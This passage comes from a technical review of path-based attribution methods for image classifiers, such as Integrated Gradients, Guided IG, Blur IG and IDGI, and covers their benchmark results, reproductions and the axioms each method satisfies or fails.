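The theoretical length is the same for all three paths, but the weighted length is shortest for the straight line and longest for Guided IG's path. Moving x₂ first triples the gradient for x₁. A greedy rule can't take this later increase into account, but a search over whole paths can, because it adds up the weighted length of the later steps before choosing the first.

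### An additional axiom, and the image results

Salek and Enguehard propose an additional axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires that there be no cancellation between features. They present a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic, but the model x₁ − 0.5x₂, discussed earlier, is a counterexample. In the proof, they wrongly assume that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. For this model, a path parallel to the gradient would leave (0, 0) in the direction (1, −0.5) and never reach (1, 1).

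On the half-moons, where the best possible score was 0.6, Geodesic IG scored 0.531 and IG scored 0.487. Occlusion, which hides features and measures the effect, scored 0.520, close to Geodesic IG.

Sampling enough points to cover the space of photographs is impossible, so the image version starts from the straight line and adjusts the points on it. It looks for points γ_i that stay near their original positions γ_i⁰ and have small gradients, by minimizing

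$$E = \sum_i \Big( \|\gamma_i - \gamma_i^0\| + \beta\,\|\nabla F(\gamma_i)\| \Big) ,$$

where β sets the balance between the two aims. (The published formula has a minus sign before β, which would draw the path towards large gradients.) Salek and Enguehard call the result a heuristic, so their theorem would not strictly apply to it even if the proof were sound.

On the 100 Pascal VOC photographs where Guided IG had failed to beat IG, hiding the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.27, compared with 0.21 for IG. Geodesic IG beat a random ranking by about twice as much as IG did. Salek and Enguehard give no error margins because the method is so slow.

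In an outside comparison on 1,001 ImageNet photographs, Martino and Tschiatschek (*FRInGe*, 2026) also found that Geodesic IG improved on IG. With ResNet-18, Geodesic IG had a deletion score of 0.135 and IG had 0.178 (lower is better). Blur IG had the best score of the three, 0.096, though they note that their test replaces pixels with blurred ones, which may favour it.

Salek and Enguehard show black fighter jets that IG misses when the baseline is black but that Geodesic IG marks. Geodesic IG's path can bend, so a black pixel can brighten along the way and darken again. Guided IG can't do this because each pixel's value only moves toward its value in the input image.

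### Paths that start at the photograph

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, had already used the classifier's gradients to build the path, and they used them to construct the baseline as well. IG² starts with the photograph and a reference picture that has a different label. It alters the photograph in small steps so that activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer moves closer to that for the reference, and the final altered photograph serves as the baseline. In the Doberman example, IG with a black baseline ignores the dog's dark fur, while IG² can credit it because those pixels change along the path.

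The user still has to choose the reference. IG² can also do badly on some data, as in the flower results above, where it got less than half of plain IG's score.

*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGMA, a method that needs neither a baseline nor a reference. At each step, SIGMA adds a random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the classifier's confidence on the two copies. It then moves the image in whichever direction lowers the confidence, and stops when the confidence falls below 1 percent. SIGMA scales the gradients at each step so that they add up to the drop in confidence, and averages the maps from seven runs.

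This scaling can distort a map. If two pixels have gradients of 5 and −5.1, they sum to −0.1, so scaling them to match a positive drop in confidence reverses both signs. SIGMA also still has a reference point, because its attributions explain the difference between the photograph and the image where the search happened to stop.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SIGMA had the best SIC score with three convolutional networks (on InceptionV3, 0.60 against 0.56 for IG and 0.53 for Guided IG), but IG scored slightly higher with a transformer. On lung scans, SIGMA's highest-ranked point fell inside the doctors' outline 58 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Guided IG and 94 percent for IG.

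SIGMA's final images look like noisy copies of the photograph to a person, but the classifier no longer recognises them. Henry and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks. Kapishnikov and colleagues had blamed the noise in IG on adversarial examples near the straight line, yet SIGMA is designed to move towards such images and still gets decent SIC scores. This is another reason to doubt that unrealistic images on the path always ruin an explanation.

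### Does a cleaner map still describe the classifier?

MA-GIG took about 5 seconds per image in Kim and colleagues' tests, compared with 2 for Guided IG and 1 for IG. A bigger drawback than speed is that its map depends on the decoder as well as the classifier. The decoder determines which pixels can change together, so two decoders can give different maps for the same classifier. If a decoder trained on everyday photographs can't reproduce a small lesion, the lesion may enter the path only when the original image replaces the last decoded one.

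MA-GIG leaves the classifier unchanged, but Salek and Enguehard say that *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), the source of the curved latent paths in the table, requires retraining it on images rebuilt by the VAE. The map then describes the retrained network, which may have learned something different from the one in use.

MA-GIG's map clearly depends on the classifier. In a weight-randomization test where higher scores mean that the map responds more consistently as random weights replace the learned ones, MA-GIG scored 0.625, Guided IG 0.308 and IG 0.073. Part of this dependence may come from the path itself, which also changes when the weights do. On the flower pictures, MA-GIG marked watermarks that often appear with certain species. This is useful to a user if the classifier relies on the watermarks, and removing them and running the classifier again would show whether it does.

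Salek and Enguehard argue that paths restricted to realistic images may obscure a model's biases, while a path shaped by the model's gradients can make them more visible. This is a serious concern when auditing a classifier that will be used on damaged or unusual pictures, because the audit must also explain its odd behaviour on them. For explaining why it recognised a finch in an ordinary photograph, gradients at realistic images seem more relevant.

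Realistic images also don't reduce the bias in the guided selection. MA-GIG still restores whatever has the smallest gradients first, which Kim and colleagues describe as restoring the background before the object. The water around a duck can therefore still return too early to receive any attribution, even if every image on the path looks natural.

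## IDGI and the large comparisons of the three paths

Blur IG, Guided IG and their successors try to improve the path from the baseline to the photograph. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that path methods add noise at every step, whatever the path, because of how they divide that step's change in score among the pixels. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), accepts any path and changes only how each step's change in score is divided.

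### Splitting each step in two

Let g be the gradient at the current image, Δ the step to the next image and d the resulting change in score. An ordinary path method credits pixel i with g_iΔ_i. Yang and colleagues split Δ into two parts. One part points along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. The other part, r, is at right angles to the gradient, and a short move in that direction leaves the score almost unchanged. For a short step, d is close to the sum of all the g_iΔ_i, so the credit becomes

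$$g_i\Delta_i \approx d\,\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2} + g_i r_i .$$

The terms g_i r_i add up to zero over all pixels. They shift credit from some pixels to others without explaining any change in the score, and Yang and colleagues regard them as noise. IDGI drops them and adds up only the first term:

$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i = \sum_{\text{steps}} d\,\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2} .$$

Each pixel's share of a step is therefore proportional to its squared gradient. Suppose two pixels each brighten by 0.1 while their gradients are 5 and −4:

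| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG credit | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| IDGI credit | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.1 |
| Part that IDGI drops | 0.439 | −0.439 | 0 |

IG gives large credits of opposite sign for a small change in the score. If the gradients were 5 and −5, the score would not change, and IDGI would give neither pixel any credit. IDGI therefore addresses the same problem as Guided IG, large gradients where the score barely changes, but keeps the straight-line path.

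### What the squares hide

IDGI squares the gradient, which removes its sign, so whenever the score rises it gives positive credit to every pixel with a nonzero gradient, including those that pull the score down. For the earlier model F = x₁ − 0.5x₂, IG gives 1 and −0.5, while IDGI gives 0.4 and 0.1, so x₂ appears to raise the score when it actually lowers it. Similarly, a dog that counts against the label "cat" could look like evidence for a cat, so using IDGI maps in XRAI could undo one of XRAI's strengths.

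IDGI's formula also leaves out how much each pixel changes. This helps with the black beetle, because a black pixel can now receive credit from a black baseline if its gradient is not zero. But on a guided path, IDGI returns credit to the pixels that Guided IG is meant to keep from receiving it. Suppose a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 brightens by 0.1 while Guided IG holds back another pixel with a gradient of 5. The score rises by 0.01, entirely because of the first pixel, but IDGI gives 99.96 percent of the credit to the second, which did not change.

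IDGI multiplies each step by its change in score, so stretches where the score is flat contribute very little. Miglani and colleagues had already found that the early part of the line gives a more faithful map than the whole line. Some of IDGI's benefit may come from giving flat stretches less weight rather than from the new split between pixels. Yang and colleagues did not test a version of IG with this weighting alone.

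### Eleven classifiers, several winners

Yang and colleagues tested the three paths with and without IDGI on 11 ImageNet classifiers, including DenseNet, ResNet, VGG and Inception networks. For each classifier, they used only the validation images that it labelled correctly, which left 33,000 to 39,000 images per classifier. Every path had 200 steps, and IG and Guided IG started from a black image.

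IDGI improved every path on every classifier and every measure. Before that change, however, the best path depended on the test. These are the scores for InceptionV3:

| Test | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | IG with IDGI | Guided IG with IDGI | Blur IG with IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score | 0.348 | 0.368 | 0.305 | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| AIC, file size | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.266 | 0.343 | 0.338 | 0.301 |
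| AIC, MS-SSIM | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.323 |
| Localization AUC | 0.679 | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.811 | 0.799 | 0.790 |

Blur IG leads clearly on AIC with file size but ties for last with MS-SSIM, much as it did on ResNet50V2.

These reversals also occur on the other classifiers. On all 11 classifiers, Blur IG has the lowest insertion score of the three paths and the highest file-size AIC. With MS-SSIM, Guided IG comes first on all 11, though by only 0.002 to 0.014. No path consistently leads on localization AUC. Blur IG leads on four classifiers, IG on three and Guided IG on two, with two ties.

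With IDGI, the straight-line path has the best insertion score, file-size AIC and localization AUC on every classifier. On these tests, changing the sharing rule improves scores more than changing the path, and changing both is worse than changing the rule alone. The comparison has no random ranking or edge detector as a control, so it gives little indication of how good any of the scores are in absolute terms.

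### The 2024 reproduction

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated most of the comparison on 10 of the 11 classifiers. They used 128 steps and PyTorch versions of the networks instead of TensorFlow ones. The published IDGI code contained only the algorithm, so they wrote much of the evaluation themselves.

IDGI usually helped, often by more than in the original. On InceptionV3, it raised IG's file-size AIC from 0.195 to 0.554. But it lowered Blur IG's score on three networks, for example from 0.617 to 0.580 on ResNet50V2, and slightly lowered IG's on ResNet152V2. With MS-SSIM, it never worsened any path's score.

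The scores of the unmodified paths are harder to reconcile with the original:

| File-size AIC | Yang and colleagues | Singhi and Kumari |
|---|---|---|
| IG, ResNet50V2 | 0.162 | 0.054 |
| Guided IG, ResNet50V2 | 0.162 | 0.048 |
| Blur IG, ResNet50V2 | 0.189 | 0.617 |
| Blur IG, VGG16 | 0.181 | 0.077 |
| Blur IG, VGG19 | 0.204 | 0.412 |

The number of steps can't explain the high ResNet50V2 score, because Blur IG scored 0.617 or 0.618 on that network with 32, 64 and 128 steps. Singhi and Kumari point out that the networks on which IDGI made results worse all have residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, and suggest that these might interact with IDGI. But VGG16 and VGG19 have similar designs and no residual connections, and Blur IG still scored five times as high on one as on the other. An unnoticed difference between runs, such as how the code prepared the images, seems at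 least as likely a cause as network design.

The MS-SSIM results conflict even more directly. Guided IG came first on all 11 classifiers in the original but last of the three unmodified paths on all ten in the reproduction. Its advantage over IG on the insertion score was reproduced on eight of the ten networks.

Singhi and Kumari did not rerun the localization tests. They found three versions of the ImageNet segmentation data, and neither Yang and colleagues nor the Google papers state which one they used or provide code for the scores. This makes it hard to check the localization results, which are much of the published evidence for XRAI, Blur IG and Guided IG.

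### How many steps are enough?

Yang and colleagues justify their rule by moving from the current image along the gradient until the score has changed by d. Singhi and Kumari show that the formula for this move relies on treating the score as a straight line near the current image. The length of the move is

$$c \approx \frac{d}{|g|} ,$$

and the approximation becomes less accurate as c grows. More steps mean a smaller d at each one, so IDGI should depend on the number of steps more than ordinary IG does.

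In the ResNet50V2 experiments, going from 32 to 128 steps raised IG's file-size AIC only from 0.047 to 0.054. With IDGI, it rose from 0.147 to 0.265, and more than half of that gain came between 64 and 128 steps. On InceptionV3, scores with IDGI had nearly levelled off by 64 steps, so a step count that is high enough for one network may be too low for another.

The usual completeness check can't detect when IDGI uses too few steps. IDGI distributes the measured change in score at each step, so its total is correct even with a handful of steps. A user has to double the number of steps instead and see whether the map changes.

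Blur IG makes poor use of its steps for another reason. Singhi and Kumari found that the image hardly changes for most of the path and sharpens visibly only in the last tenth of the steps. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that most of the evidence for a steel arch bridge appeared below σ = 6. If equal steps in σ run from 35 down to 0, 83 percent of them lie above that level. With IDGI, steps that leave the score unchanged add nothing to the map. Singhi and Kumari think this is why Blur IG with IDGI scored lower than IG with IDGI on InceptionV3.

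### Different maps from the same photograph

Singhi and Kumari also noticed that Guided IG maps computed on a GPU looked starkly different from those computed on a CPU. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, and Guided IG seems prone to amplifying such differences. A tiny change in a gradient can move a pixel across the cut-off for selection, which changes the next image, its gradients and the next selection.

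The stability test compared InceptionV3's maps for photographs before and after they were saved as JPEG files at 75 percent quality. The table gives the negative logarithm of the mean squared difference between the maps, so higher values mean greater stability.

| Path | Alone | With IDGI |
|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 3.466 | 8.778 |
| IG | 2.619 | 8.949 |
| Guided IG | 0.845 | 8.029 |

Guided IG was the least stable. Its mean squared difference was about 6 times that of IG if the logarithm is natural, or about 60 times if it is base 10. Singhi and Kumari do not specify the base.

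Some of the very large apparent improvement from IDGI could come from smaller attributions rather than a steadier pattern, because squared differences also shrink when the attributions are small. IG's positive and negative attributions can be many times larger than the change in score they explain, whereas IDGI's attributions at any one step never add up to more than that change.

Myana, Jha and Wu's later paper, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), supports this suspicion. They added small random changes to 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest resulting change in each map. Measured by the absolute size of that change, IDGI was 50 to 177 times as stable as IG, depending on the network. When they divided the change by the size of the map and by the relative change in the photograph, IDGI was only 1.3 to 10 times as stable. Blur IG was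 more stable than IDGI on this relative measure for all six networks.

Whether Guided IG is more stable than IG also depends on the measure. It was more stable in absolute terms on every network, but less stable in relative terms on four of the six. Myana and colleagues left it out of a further test that searches for the most damaging small change, because the way it selects pixels makes its map change abruptly as the image changes.

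### IG and IDGI as choices of weighting

Myana and colleagues base their method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), on a general formula. At each step, a method gives pixel i a weight w_i and credits it with w_i d. The weight is proportional to g_i² for IDGI. For IG it is roughly proportional to g_i, and exactly proportional only if all pixels move by the same amount.

ERIG requires the weighted average of the squared gradients to reach a set level, so that pixels with large gradients get enough weight. Among all weightings that meet this condition, it chooses the most even one, as measured by entropy. The solution is

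$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}} ,$$

where the temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. Myana and colleagues set it to 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

For the gradients 5 and −4, ERIG's weights are 0.95 and 0.05, while IDGI's are 0.61 and 0.39. If both gradients are ten times smaller, IDGI's weights stay the same, but ERIG's become 0.51 and 0.49. ERIG thus concentrates credit when gradients are large and spreads it almost evenly when they are small. But ERIG also gives some weight to pixels with a gradient of zero, so it can credit a pixel that the network ignores.

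Myana and colleagues compared the methods on six networks, with 200 steps for each path. The table shows the results for ResNet101. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap with object outlines, averaged over 19 cut-offs. The last column gives the time per step.

| Method | Insertion | AIC, MS-SSIM | IoU | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.684 | 0.078 | 1.6 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.550 | 0.045 | 31.7 |
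| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.635 | 0.064 | 9.4 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.021 | 1.9 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.661 | 0.162 | 2.0 |

Guided IG takes about 20 times as long per step as IG, and Blur IG takes about 6 times as long. Among the three unmodified paths, Guided IG had the lowest AIC on all six networks. This agrees with the 2024 reproduction but not with the original results. Plain IG had a better AIC than IDGI on one network, and IDGI did better on the other five.

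IDGI and ERIG score almost the same on insertion and AIC, as expected, since both rank pixels by squared gradient within a step and these tests depend only on the ranking. Their IoU scores differ because IoU also depends on the size of the values. IDGI gives a few pixels extremely large values, so hardly any others pass a cut-off based on the maximum. These extreme values don't lower a localization AUC, which helps to explain how IDGI could improve localization in 2023 and come last in 2026.

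All of the IoU scores are low. On ResNet101, IDGI marks so few pixels that its pixel accuracy, 0.63, must be close to the background's share of the picture. Objects would then fill about 37 percent of the average picture, so marking every pixel would give an IoU of about 0.37, more than twice ERIG's 0.162.

ERIG's largest gains are on absolute stability and a measure of noise, but more even attributions score better on both. Dividing every attribution by ten improves the noise score without changing the pattern, and a uniform map would get a perfect score. In the experiments with different temperatures, the noise score kept improving as the weights approached uniformity, while localization got worse beyond a moderate temperature. Myana and colleagues accept that low noise alone does not make an explanation faithful.

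They also tried a version that restores the sign of each gradient. IoU rose on every network, to between 0.18 and 0.25. They attribute this to gradients on the object keeping the same sign along the path, while those on the background alternate and cancel out. XRAI keeps signs for a similar reason, but there the cancelling happens between neighbouring pixels. Insertion scores, however, fell by 0.04 to 0.30, so no single treatment of the sign suits both tests.

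### Medical images and transformers

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the University of California, Davis, compared 11 methods on three networks: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The test images were 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. All path methods used 50 steps.

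The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives the ImageNet scores. For deletion, lower is better.

| Network and test | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | IDGI on IG | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.320 | 0.279 | 0.259 | 0.377 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| ViT-Base, insertion | 0.404 | 0.390 | 0.349 | 0.406 | 0.525 |
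| ViT-Base, deletion | 0.143 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.138 |
| CLIP, insertion | 0.298 | 0.307 | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.384 |
| CLIP, deletion | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.248 |

Guided IG has the best deletion score of all 11 methods on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, but it scores worse than IG on insertion for both. Myana and colleagues had also run a removal test, in which Guided IG came last of the three paths on all six networks. Grad-CAM is far ahead on insertion and, except on ViT-Base, far behind on deletion. IDGI clearly beats IG on insertion only on ResNet-50.

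This benchmark rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before testing its stability, which removes most of the advantage of maps with small values. IDGI's maps still changed less than IG's on ResNet-50 (0.120 against 0.350) and CLIP, but more on ViT-Base (0.641 against 0.256). Guided IG was slightly less stable than IG on all three networks, with a much smaller gap than in the JPEG test.

The medical results vary just as widely. With ResNet-50, Guided IG tied with IG for the best insertion score on one set of organ scans (0.556), but had the worst score of all 11 methods on cross-sectional retinal scans (0.330, against 0.612 for IG and 0.645 for Blur IG). Blur IG had the best insertion score on breast ultrasound. When Kowsar and colleagues averaged ranks over all measures, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP.

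Those average ranks should be read with caution. The supplement's columns for AIC and its softmax counterpart are identical to three decimals for every method, so the averages probably count one measurement twice. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 2.67 in the main paper but 4.50 in the supplement. The individual scores are safer to rely on, and they support the main conclusion that no method is best in every comparison.

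### When the measures disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) describes LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 measures to 17 methods. LATEC includes plain IG but not XRAI, Blur IG or Guided IG, so it cannot rank the three revisions. It shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of measure, even among measures meant to test the same thing.

On images, Klein and colleagues ranked IG first of 17 methods by deletion, fifth by insertion and 13th by two other measures of faithfulness. They then tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. For IG, the measures did so in only a third of the combinations of network and data set, compared with 44 percent for the average method.

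As with IDGI, the stability results depended on whether a measure used the absolute or the relative change in the map. IG came first on two absolute measures and 11th or 12th on three relative ones. A paper that reported only one type could present IG as either very stable or rather unstable.

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over from one network to another, although those of Grad-CAM and its relatives vary more. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the network. The studies differ in their methods and measures, and Klein and colleagues combine many more measures, which may smooth out differences between networks. Neither result justifies choosing a path for a new network without testing it on that network.

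Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranked well on faithfulness and stability across the types of data they tested. It keeps IG's straight path but averages over many baselines drawn from real data. Its average faithfulness rank on images was 5.9, against 7.5 for plain IG, which suggests that comparisons of paths should also vary the baseline. No comparison from Yang and colleagues onwards included XRAI, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from Google's own tests and the smaller medical studies.

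## Which mathematical guarantees survive a change of path

Benchmark results conflict on which path gives the best maps. Developers of path methods also argue for them without test images. They list properties that a sensible attribution method should have, called axioms, and prove which methods have them. Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG this way in 2017. Blur IG, Guided IG and IDGI each lack some of the properties that IG has.

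### Six axioms and four methods

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions. The other axioms limit how a method may divide that sum among the features:

- Dummy: a feature that never affects the score gets an attribution of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.
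- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged if one adjusts the model to match.
- Non-decreasing positivity: if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the score, no feature gets a negative attribution.

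The last axiom comes from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). The table shows which axioms hold when IDGI uses the straight-line path.

| Axiom | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG | IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry preservation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
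| Affine scale invariance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All four methods satisfy dummy because an unused feature has a gradient of zero everywhere. They satisfy implementation invariance because they use only the network's scores and gradients. But this invariance assumes exact arithmetic, and Guided IG's maps seem sensitive to rounding.

IDGI fails affine scale invariance even on a simple model. For F = x₁ + x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, IDGI gives each an attribution of 1. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, it goes from 0 to 2 and its gradient falls to 0.5. IDGI divides credit in proportion to the squared gradients, so the attributions become 1.6 and 0.4. IG gives 1 and 1 in both cases.

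Guided IG's attributions can change when one input's units change, because it moves the inputs with the smallest gradients first and the units affect which gradient is smallest. For F = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, it moves x₁ first and attributes 1 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. If x₂ is measured in units a quarter as large, it moves x₂ first and attributes 2 to each. Rescaling every pixel from 0–1 to 0–255 doesn't cause this problem, since it changes all gradients by the same factor. The problem matters more for medical records that combine a patient's age in years with blood pressure.

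The table omits XRAI's ranking of regions because the axioms apply to signed shares of a score, not to ranks. Linearity, for instance, would require adding two rankings. Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as an aggregation layer over IG. The underlying pixel attributions keep IG's guarantees, but the ranking doesn't keep all of them. A pixel that the network never uses has an attribution of zero, yet it can rank first if its segment has a high average.

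### The uniqueness claim behind Blur IG

Xu and colleagues justify path methods with a proposition that only path methods always satisfy dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and completeness. For the proof, they cite Eric Friedman's 2004 work on dividing a shared cost among the people whose demands create it. In that setting, a larger demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a classifier's score can fall when a pixel brightens, and attributions can be negative, so Lundstrom and colleagues argue that the result doesn't carry over to neural networks.

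Friedman's theorem concerns monotone paths, on which no feature ever turns back on its way from baseline to input. It also allows averages over several such paths. As a counterexample, Lundstrom and colleagues use a path that goes once around the unit square before following the diagonal. For F = x₁x₂², the attributions are:

| Part of the path | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
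| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The score never falls when either feature rises, so neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths can give a negative attribution here. The looping path does give a negative attribution, yet it satisfies all four axioms if one stretches the same loop to fit every baseline and input.

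This method is still a path method under the Blur IG paper's definition, which doesn't require paths to be monotone. If the proposition uses that definition, the counterexample does not refute it, but Friedman's theorem does not prove it either. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether a similar claim holds for averages of paths of any shape.

Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs the claim. For smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom together with dummy, linearity and completeness exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep linear term to the model so that the score never falls and Friedman's theorem applies, then uses linearity to subtract the extra term. The result extends to networks with ReLU units, under a technical condition on where the paths cross the network's kinks.

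The repaired theorem doesn't cover Blur IG, because its path isn't monotone. For example, a blur might move each pixel in a row with values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 towards its neighbours until all three equal 0.5. The first pixel starts and ends at 0.5, but its brighter neighbour raises it to about 0.58 in between.

Let the score be F = x₁x₂. As the row sharpens, the first pixel brightens while the second is still fairly dim, then darkens again once the second is bright. The first pixel therefore loses more credit while darkening than it gained while brightening, and its final attribution is −0.02, while the second pixel's is 0.22. Moving the pixels directly from 0.5 to their final values never lowers the score, so non-decreasing positivity requires both attributions to be at least zero.

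### Changing the units of one pixel

Blur IG also fails affine scale invariance, one of the four axioms in the proposition that Xu and colleagues use to support the method. Blurring mixes the values of neighbouring pixels, so the result depends on whether those pixels use the same scale.

For the model F = x₁ − x₂ and a white pixel (x₁ = 1) next to a black one (x₂ = 0), Blur IG attributes 0.5 to each pixel. If the second pixel is instead stored inverted, as u = 1 − x₂, the same model becomes x₁ + u − 1. The picture and its score are unchanged, but both stored values are now 1. Blurring equal values doesn't change them, so both attributions drop to zero.

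Affine scale invariance compares attributions from matching baselines, whereas Blur IG makes a new baseline from the stored values. Blur IG would violate the axiom even with a fixed baseline, because the shape of its path depends on the image's content. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the axiom forces a path method to use one path shape for all images, stretched to fit each baseline and input.

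This failure is mostly harmless for photographs. The weights of a blur add up to 1, so applying the same change of scale to every pixel before or after blurring gives the same result. Storing the whole photograph as a negative, or rescaling an entire colour channel, therefore leaves Blur IG's attributions unchanged.

(The Blur IG paper also states the axiom with the adjustment to the model the wrong way round, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. In that form, the model F = x with an input of 1 would need the same attribution as the model 2x with an input of 2. Completeness from a baseline of zero makes these attributions 1 and 4.)

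### Symmetry when pixels have positions

Blur IG breaks symmetry preservation because a pixel's path depends on its neighbours. For example, a row with values 1, 1 and 0 blurs to 2/3 everywhere. If the score is again F = x₁x₂, the first two pixels are interchangeable in the model and have equal values at both ends of the path, so the axiom requires equal attributions. Blur IG gives them 0.24 and 0.32. A straight path from the same blurred row gives 0.28 to each.

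The second pixel gets more attribution because it is next to the black pixel, so it returns to full brightness later than the first pixel does. By then the first pixel is brighter, which makes the second pixel's gradient larger.

Xu and colleagues reply that symmetry preservation does not depend on where the two features are. They think it makes sense only for inputs without "geometry", such as text. They instead require the blur's kernel to be symmetric, which gives Blur IG a geometric symmetry. If mirroring a photograph never changes the score, then mirroring it also mirrors its map.

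The reply is reasonable for real classifiers, since two pixels are hardly ever interchangeable for a network that recognises shapes. But the output of the model in the example doesn't depend on the black pixel, and that pixel still changes how Blur IG divides the credit between the other two. A difference between two areas on a Blur IG map can therefore come from surroundings that the classifier doesn't use.

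### Does Guided IG preserve symmetry?

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features never changes the score, and that the two have equal values in both the baseline and the input. Wherever their values are equal, their gradients are equal too, so Guided IG selects both or neither. If it selects both, they move at the same rate because they have the same distance to cover. Their values therefore stay equal along the whole path, and they receive the same attribution.

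Kapishnikov and colleagues are right that Guided IG keeps this property, provided that the software treats tied gradients equally. Their published pseudocode does so, because it selects every feature at or below the cut-off. Sarpong and Commey say that Guided IG loses the property because its path depends on the gradients. That dependence does not undermine the proof, because renumbering the features renumbers their gradients in the same way, and the path changes to match. Sarpong and Commey also describe the method as following the steepest gradients, which reverses its rule. The proof would work even for the reversed rule, since two equal gradients are either both among the largest or both not.

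Symmetry preservation gives little protection in practice, because Guided IG's results can change abruptly when gradients are nearly tied. Consider

$$F = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 ,$$

with a black baseline and an image whose pixels are 1, 1 and 0. The third pixel never moves, so the model acts like x₁x₂ and the first two pixels get 0.5 each. Now raise the third pixel to 0.001. After the first tiny step, the gradient for x₂ is slightly larger than the one for x₁, so Guided IG holds x₂ back and moves x₁ to its final value. With very small steps, the attributions become (0, 1.001, 0). A barely visible change in one pixel has moved half of the credit between the other two.

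IG cannot jump like this on a smooth model. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for pixel values between 0 and 1, if no gradient exceeds M and the gradients change at a rate of at most L, then a small change in the image changes any IG attribution by at most M + L/2 times the size of that change. In the example, that limit is less than 0.003. They also show that the guarantee can fail for networks with ReLU units, which include many image classifiers.

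### Linearity fails for Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues list additivity, the main part of linearity, as a subject for further study. The model used earlier to show how Guided IG can hide an interaction settles the question:

| Model | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| 2x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two results | 2 | 1 |
| Guided IG for x₁ + 2x₁x₂ | 3 | 0 |

For the model 2x₁x₂, the two gradients stay equal, so Guided IG moves both features together. Adding x₁ to the model makes the gradients unequal, so Guided IG moves x₂ first and gives it no credit. For x₁ + 2x₁x₂, IG gives (2, 1) whether one explains the terms together or explains them separately and adds the results, because its path is the same for every model. Blur IG is linear for the same reason.

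Lundstrom and colleagues prove that under dummy and linearity, a feature's attribution depends only on the input, the baseline and that feature's own gradient. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁ with or without the extra term, yet Guided IG gives x₂ an attribution of 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Under Guided IG, changing how the model uses one pixel can therefore change another pixel's attribution, even if the model uses that second pixel exactly as before.

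IDGI isn't linear either. It gives (1, 0) for x₁ and (0, −0.5) for −0.5x₂, but for the combined model x₁ − 0.5x₂ it gives (0.4, 0.1) instead of their sum, (1, −0.5).

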